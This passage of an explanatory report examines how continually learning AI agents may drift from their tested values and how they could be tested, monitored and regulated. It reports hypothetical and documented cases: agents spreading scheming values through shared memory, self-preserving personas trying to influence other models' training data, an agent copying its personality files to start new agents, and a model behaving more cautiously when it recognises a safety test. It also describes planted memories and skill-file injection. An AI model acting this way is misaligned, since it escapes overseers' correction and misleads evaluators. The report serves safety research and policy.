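An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Subramani and colleagues claim that an agent doing open-ended work has to question its subgoals, for example by asking whether an experiment is still worth running. They expect that in some circumstances it will question its higher goals too. An agent with lasting memory could then save its conclusions, whereas a chatbot without one loses them when the session ends.

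Such thinking may lead an agent to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Richard Ngo calls this "value systematization". His main example is a person who starts with common-sense morality and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare. The result might be good, such as greater concern for animals, but it could also be terrible if the person concludes that ending all suffering would justify mass killing.

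Subramani and colleagues list several possible triggers. An agent may find that being helpful conflicts with being honest and decide which matters more. It may meet a situation that its instructions don't cover. Its developer may also ask it to reflect. For example, Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will examine its core values and endorse them.

A new view of the world could also change an agent's goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's welfare. An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly decide that consciousness, as it had understood it, does not exist, and would then need to work out what to value instead.

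The step from questioning subgoals to questioning final goals is the weakest part of the argument. A person planning a train journey can question whether to change trains at Leeds without questioning whether to travel at all. Developers may also train agents not to question their instructions, and an agent that does reflect on its values may end up endorsing them.

Researchers disagree about how likely these outcomes are. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, the same team reports a survey of only ten AI safety researchers, one of whom asked for their answers not to appear. The team describes the survey as "fairly low-effort". Eight of nine respondents thought that language-model agents that learn continually would reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant drift in the first such systems able to do most jobs. One respondent thought that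 conflicting tendencies or unfamiliar situations would be the most likely triggers of drift, and that an agent with a single settled goal would have less reason to change it.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tested whether agents revise their highest goals through reflection, so the case for this pathway is based on argument and analogy with people.

### Goals that spread between copies

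Copies of a model can already influence one another indirectly. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that encourage users to share "seed prompts", which other people can use to bring up the same persona. Agents with a shared memory would not need people to pass the prompts on. Early forms of shared memory include an instruction file that several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work from, and a system described by Li that improves shared skills using the experience of many users.

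In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that an AI could be well behaved when released and become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. "Memetic" here means spreading from one agent to another as ideas spread between people. Mallen expects the desire for long-term influence to spread especially well, because agents with that desire have a reason to pass their values on to later copies, unlike agents that care only about finishing today's task.

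Subramani and colleagues say this fits the documented cases in which models tried to influence other models' training data. Those models were playing personas that valued self-preservation or self-replication, so the cases show what such a persona may do, but not that a model would develop one by itself.

A commenter on Mallen's essay objects that competition between text memories is probably milder than reinforcement learning, so if reinforcement learning did not make a model seek power, this competition is unlikely to do so. The commenter adds that this is less reassuring if a developer worked hard to prevent scheming during training and then did nothing after release. In the survey, one respondent questioned whether spread between copies is a separate mechanism, and another thought it already mattered for current agents.

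The three pathways could also combine. Subramani and colleagues describe an agent that picks up a bad goal in one kind of work, turns it into a general goal through reflection, and then passes it to other copies of itself. The full sequence is less likely than any one step because all three would have to happen.

### Planted memories and skills

An attacker could also steer an agent by planting a false memory or a harmful skill. Li's survey cites evidence that personal assistants with extensive permissions can heavily trust their skill files. Instructions hidden in a skill file may therefore have more influence than the same instructions on a web page.

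*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and concluded that stored information can become unsafe even if it was originally legitimate. Suppose an agent notes that a manager approved one purchase without a second signature. If the agent later summarises this as "purchases don't need a second signature", it has turned a true record of one event into a false rule. An attacker could exploit the same process by planting a note that looks harmless when the agent saves it.

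A planted memory may do nothing for many sessions and then affect a decision when the agent retrieves it. Deleting the original may not help if the agent has already copied its content into summaries, skills or another agent's memory. Proving that an agent has recovered means checking everywhere the information might still have an effect, whereas one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on controlling what agents store and retrieve, but little on repairing later copies or on whether a problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

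### Bounded and readable updates

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque. Bounded updates keep the agent from drifting arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release, and readable updates let people see what the agent has learned.

A small text memory attached to a frozen model is usually easy to inspect and undo. A person or another model can search it for worrying goals, filter what the agent keeps, and delete the memory to restore the tested model. Changes from repeated weight training are usually hard to inspect and undo. These differences are a matter of degree, however. Researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes, and some memory systems store a model's internal activity instead of text, which can make them hard to read even though the weights stay fixed.

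The experiments suggest that being able to read an agent's memory is not enough to catch a harmful change in its behavior. In the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the models were frozen and every text note came from a harmless task. A reviewer checking each note for harmful content would probably have approved them all. Someone reading the service agent's logs would have been more likely to notice that it had linked refunds with high ratings. Deleting the memory still helps in either case, because the underlying model has not changed.

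Text also has the disadvantage of being easier to copy than weights. A writer known as Egg Syntax describes a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them. The agent would not need to steal a model's weights, which are much larger and usually better protected. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about opaque memories that many agents share.

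Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release agents with unbounded and opaque updates. But competition from open models could push companies to do so if such agents turned out to be much more capable. Companies might also use them internally for difficult research while releasing only fixed snapshots. The researchers are unsure whether the main risk would come from internal or public use.

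### How lifelong learning could make agents safer

Good character training might prevent many of these changes. Subramani and colleagues suggest that if a model's values are deep enough, its work and reflection may never override them. Some results from Zhao and colleagues fit this idea. On the web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out fewer harmful requests with its notes than any other model did without them. In the simulated home, however, Claude had the highest rate both before and after learning. Zhao and colleagues did not test character training, so the web result may have another cause.

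Readable memories would also let developers check what an agent knows and what it has decided to keep, in addition to monitoring its current reasoning and actions. A comment on the post by Subramani and colleagues suggests that an agent's choices about what to remember may be a better guide to its values than its answers, because those choices are harder to fake.

Developers might also be able to correct mistakes sooner. When an agent misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could train it to handle that situation properly instead of adding another line to its standing instructions. Survey respondents similarly suggested putting labelled examples of good and bad behaviour into an agent's memory. GPT-4o's stored refusals give this idea some experimental support, but they also made the model worse at harmless tasks. Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that teaches skills well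 may not teach values as well.

An agent with a detailed memory could also explain its own behaviour better. Some current systems discard a model's reasoning after each answer, so the model may lack the information it needs to explain its actions later. A lasting record would preserve that information, though the agent would still have to report it honestly.

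## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

A safety test before release covers only the version tested. If the system then learns from use, the result becomes less reliable, and copies with different users may need separate tests. Researchers have proposed simulating many possible learning histories before release and forecasting how each copy will change. Developers can also limit what a system may learn, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act and US rules for medical devices let developers make some changes without a new approval only if they described those changes in advance.

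### When the tested version is no longer in use

If a model stays frozen after release, its test results apply until the next version, because people are using the same model that was tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) shows how this can fail, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot can become less safe even if nobody attacks it. Users often object when it refuses a request, and many have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. If CodeBot learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often. Conversations with security researchers could also teach it how to exploit software flaws. It might learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously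 there than with ordinary users.

Testing again after every change is rarely practical. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce up to 720,000 new versions a day. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's test results, would soon be out of date. Developers also couldn't repeat alignment training for every version, because reinforcement learning from human feedback is a large and expensive stage of training.

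Frequent testing can also distort the results. If the system learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

Chan suggests two methods that might still work on a system that keeps changing, one of which is to run separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs during use. Classifiers called probes need less computation and read the model's internal activity instead. They perform about as well as classifiers built on language models, but a probe fitted to the released model could become unreliable as the model changes.

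The other method is metamorphic testing, which compares a system's answers to related questions without needing to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night. This test still works if the laws change, but a car that broke the law equally often at both times would pass. Chan notes that neither method has yet been applied to continual learning, and expects that they will not be enough.

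### Simulating many learning histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. They describe its behaviour in terms of capabilities (what it can do, such as planning ahead) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests).

In their notation, a system's answers follow the probabilities

p(y | z, x)

where x is the input, y is the answer and z is everything the system has kept from the past, including memories and changed weights. In a frozen system, z never changes. In a learning system it changes with each interaction, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Since z is usually too large to examine directly, testers measure capabilities and propensities instead. They also need to track specific facts and permissions. An agent that remembers a password can do things it could not do before,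 even if its general abilities are the same.

The tests would take place in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real users:

1. Testers start many copies of the system and give each one a different history. They can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks.
2. Each copy receives feedback and learns by the same methods it would use after release.
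3. At regular intervals, the testers pause learning and measure the copy's capabilities and propensities.
4. They resume learning and repeat the process to see how these develop.

The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each one is. They would also provide training data for a monitor, a program that forecasts a copy's behaviour from its current state and likely future inputs. The monitor could warn developers if a copy was becoming dangerous or too hard to predict.

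Pacchiardi and colleagues present a proposal rather than experimental results. The closest example they cite is a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence builds up in its context.

Testers would need to simulate a very large number of histories in a sandbox to rule out rare failures. Suppose they simulate 1,000 and none ends badly. Even if these histories perfectly represent real use, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million copies in use, that would be about 3,000 failures.

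### Why forecasts may fail

Small differences between copies may grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasting. If the gap between a copy's predicted and actual behaviour doubled every ten updates, an initial error of 0.001 would reach 1 after about 100 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 33 updates.

A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, depending on where it starts. For example, a customer-service agent might decide whether to give refunds by copying what it did in most of its stored cases. If it gave refunds in 40% of those cases at the start, it will move towards never giving them, and if it gave them in 60%, it will move towards always giving them. Testers who start every copy below half will never see an agent that always gives refunds. The service agent in the previous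 section may have crossed a similar threshold when one well-rated refund led to many more.

Testers can demonstrate either problem with a few examples, but no number of good histories can prove that it is absent. Failure rates measured in ordinary use also no longer apply when an attacker searches for the rare inputs that lead to bad behaviour.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to be easier to forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, under which copies of a system given the same inputs become more alike. This makes long-term behaviour more predictable but can cause forgetting. If each update halves the differences left by earlier inputs, less than 0.1% of an early lesson's effect remains after ten updates. A lifelong learner would therefore need a rule that stabilises some behaviour without erasing useful experience.

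Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that developers already explore possible changes by fine-tuning models and trying to provoke bad behaviour before release. They reply that these tests don't take into account the experience of each copy after release, which a monitor could use. Another objection is that output filters are enough. Filters can catch clearly harmful answers, but may miss a new ability or detect it too late.

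A more serious objection is that no general-purpose learner can avoid these forecasting problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this may be true, and argue that researchers should start collecting evidence on today's systems with memory. Even an unreliable forecast could be useful if the monitor detected when the forecast was unreliable and paused learning.

### Limiting what can change

Developers can test each update before it takes effect and release it to a few users first. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a common form of staged release in which developers send randomly chosen users to a new version and compare its results with those of the current one. Developers also offer previews to selected organisations. These methods work for a shared model but are harder to use if every user's copy learns separately.

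There may also be little time for testing. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the coding company Cursor already updates one of its models several times a day. A developer could instead collect a day's updates, test their combined effect overnight and release them together. The system would adapt more slowly, but users would always have a tested version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a cap on drift, which would trigger new tests when a system moved too far from the version that regulators or developers had assessed. The cap has to measure change from that version because small changes can add up. If each update were compared only with the one before and could lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, the rate could fall by 20 points over 20 updates without triggering new tests.

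An average can also hide dangerous changes. Suppose one question in 10,000 is a dangerous request, and the system goes from answering 1% of these requests to answering 99%. The share of all questions it answers rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. A useful cap would therefore measure safety separately from general behaviour.

If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore an earlier version. For a system whose weights change, this requires a saved copy, and restoring it also discards everything useful the system has learned since the copy was made. With a detailed log of updates, the developer could repeat the harmless ones.

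Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two further controls. A gate would stop a system from accumulating more experience than its monitor can reliably forecast. If forecasts are reliable for 100 interactions, for example, learning could pause after 100 until someone retests the system. A circuit-breaker would pause or reverse learning when the monitor detects a problem.

Freezing the parts of a network responsible for safe behaviour would be a stricter limit, but current networks have no separate set of weights for safety. Even when some parts are frozen, training the rest can cause forgetting, as it did in the robot policy GR00T.

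Researchers might instead monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour. If they knew which 50 features of a model produced its refusals, they could check those features after every update and might notice a problem before the model's answers changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says methods for tracking such features as a model learns are not yet mature.

### Can people inspect an agent's skills?

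A hierarchical agent may be easier to check if its skills are separate and have names. For example, a reviewer can read one of Voyager's Minecraft programs, run it alone or delete it. An option learned inside a neural network may have only a number, so the reviewer has to infer its purpose from its behaviour.

Deleting a named skill can still have unintended effects, because later skills in Voyager, CompoNet and PackNet can depend on earlier ones. An agent built on a language model might also write the same skill again, because the model still has the knowledge it used the first time.

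A skill within a single network is harder to isolate from the broader abilities that support it. Chan cites 2025 work by Michaud and colleagues suggesting that skills build on one another and are not confined to one place in the network.

Inspecting each skill separately can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading a customer list and sending an email are ordinary office skills, but together they can leak private data. A reviewer needs to test both the individual skills and how the higher level chooses and combines them.

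A direct test would be to remove a skill that an agent needs for a known harmful behaviour, then measure whether the behaviour stops and whether the agent's other skills still work. The agent should then keep learning, to see whether the behaviour returns. Running the same test on learned internal options would show how much it helps for skills to be separate and named.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

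*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the original assessment must have covered the change.

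Suppose a hiring tool retrains every month. Its provider documents and tests a planned range of changes: accuracy stays above 85%, and the selection rates for men and women differ by no more than 3 percentage points. If the difference reaches 4 points in a later version, the change is outside that range and may require a new assessment.

For hiring and most of the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it both sets the range and checks it. CERRE points out that a provider can define the first assessment broadly to leave room for later changes, or define it narrowly and repeat it more often. A broad range is useful only if the provider has tested enough of it. Simulated learning histories could supply some of the test evidence, but a provider would struggle to describe in advance the changes to an agent that may learn almost anything.

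CERRE uses a hiring tool to show how hard it can be to classify a change. At first, the tool ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the company also used it to assess employees for promotion, with new data and a feature that analyses videos, this would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the smaller changes in the table would count as substantial.

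| Change to the hiring tool | Why it may matter |
|---|---|
| Using it for every job the company advertises | It affects more people, in jobs the first assessment may not have covered |
| Retraining it on the latest 12 months of applications | Its performance may change for some groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off | Its risks may change even though its code and training data have not |
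| Replacing the underlying language model | Its accuracy may change considerably |

A small change to one system can also affect others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update that improves the estimates for elderly patients may fall within the first provider's plan but make the alarms less reliable, because the second system was tested with the old estimates. The combination may then become less safe without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

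Feedback loops are another risk for systems that keep learning. A hiring tool that learns from a company's employees may reinforce its earlier bias if its own shortlists determine who gets hired. Article 15 of the Act deals with such loops. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left that article unchanged but let companies use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in more circumstances, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The new permission does not itself require companies to look for bias.

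The amendment, which postponed many of the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, gives the rules' new dates as 2 December 2027 for separately listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a system changes gradually through learning, it could be hard to say when this exemption ends.

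The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. A CERRE paper recommends that these include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance for medical software does. Apple and Microsoft are members of CERRE and supported or contributed to its series on the Act, but CERRE's policy requires academic independence and the paper presents only its author's views.

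### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without seeking separate authorisation for each one, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency published its final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

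Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the main parts of a plan: the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

A manufacturer of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require every new version to find at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test images, without raising more false alarms than the current version. It should also consider whether retraining for the new scanners could make the software worse on the old ones. A version that failed the tests would not be released. A plan limited to strokes and new scanners would not cover changing the software to detect tumours as well.

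Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and explains how labelling and quality rules apply and when a change still requires a new submission. The FDA reviews a plan for changes as part of the application, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own planned changes. Both work best when a system has a clear purpose and measurable results, such as the share of strokes found, but a general assistant has no single comparable test.

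### Compute thresholds and duties at release

Some AI laws apply certain rules only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend gives the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities at release, but it becomes less useful if the model gains new abilities afterwards.

A 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint makes the same point using an experiment with SEAL, the method in which a model writes its own training notes. A model with a billion weights solved none of the puzzles in a test at first, but solved more than 70% after training itself this way. The result shows that a model's size at release can be a poor guide to what it can do later. It does not show that a small model could teach itself to be dangerous, because it concerns only one type of puzzle.

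A law could also count the computing power used for later updates. But learning might be spread over thousands of copies that each use very little, and an agent that stores skills as text can gain abilities without further training.

Audits at release can also miss later changes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model that is unable to help build a biological weapon when it is released, but gradually gains relevant knowledge while working in a university or drug company's laboratory. Some legal scholars prefer rules that regulate AI companies' policies and practices instead of individual models. Regulators wouldn't have to choose which models to cover, but the rules could still miss important changes if they applied only to development before release.

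Lawmakers could require monitoring of each copy, or restrict the kinds of learning that developers allow. Monitoring would be easier on a company's own servers than on users' computers, but it could expose private information in either case. Restrictions on learning would avoid some of that surveillance, but might prevent useful adaptation. Wilf-Townsend stresses that all this is speculative, because continual learning may turn out to be little more than better memory, or may never work well enough for general use.

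### Who should be liable?

Wilf-Townsend asks who should pay if an insurance agent's AI tool learns to discriminate. In this example, the original developer had prevented this behaviour, and another company had adapted the model for insurers. The insurance agent then unintentionally changes the model through ordinary use. The insurance agent is closest to the cause, but probably knows the least about how to prevent the discrimination.

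The companies that train the most advanced models now usually have the most expertise in them and the most control over their behaviour. Continual learning could change this by giving users more influence over models they do not understand. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible if they deliberately train a model to do something illegal. Even then, the developer might share responsibility for making this possible, particularly if the user can't be found or can't afford to pay.

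The Mint column proposes a clearer division, modelled on electricity supply. An electricity company is responsible up to the meter, and the household for everything beyond it. Similarly, AI developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, but would not be liable for what happened after users trained the model further. The organisation using the model would be strictly liable for any harm, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

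This would encourage organisations to be careful, and would give victims someone to sue. But a developer that supplies a learning model also chooses how it learns, and that choice continues to affect the model's behaviour after the sale. The proposal also depends on safeguards that survive continual learning, and researchers have not yet demonstrated that safeguards can last through many rounds of training.

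Courts would also need evidence of what caused the harm. The fault might lie in the original training, in later learning or in how the two interacted. With a log of updates and saved versions of the system, investigators could test when the behaviour first appeared. Without these records, a victim might prove that a system caused harm but not who was responsible for the change.
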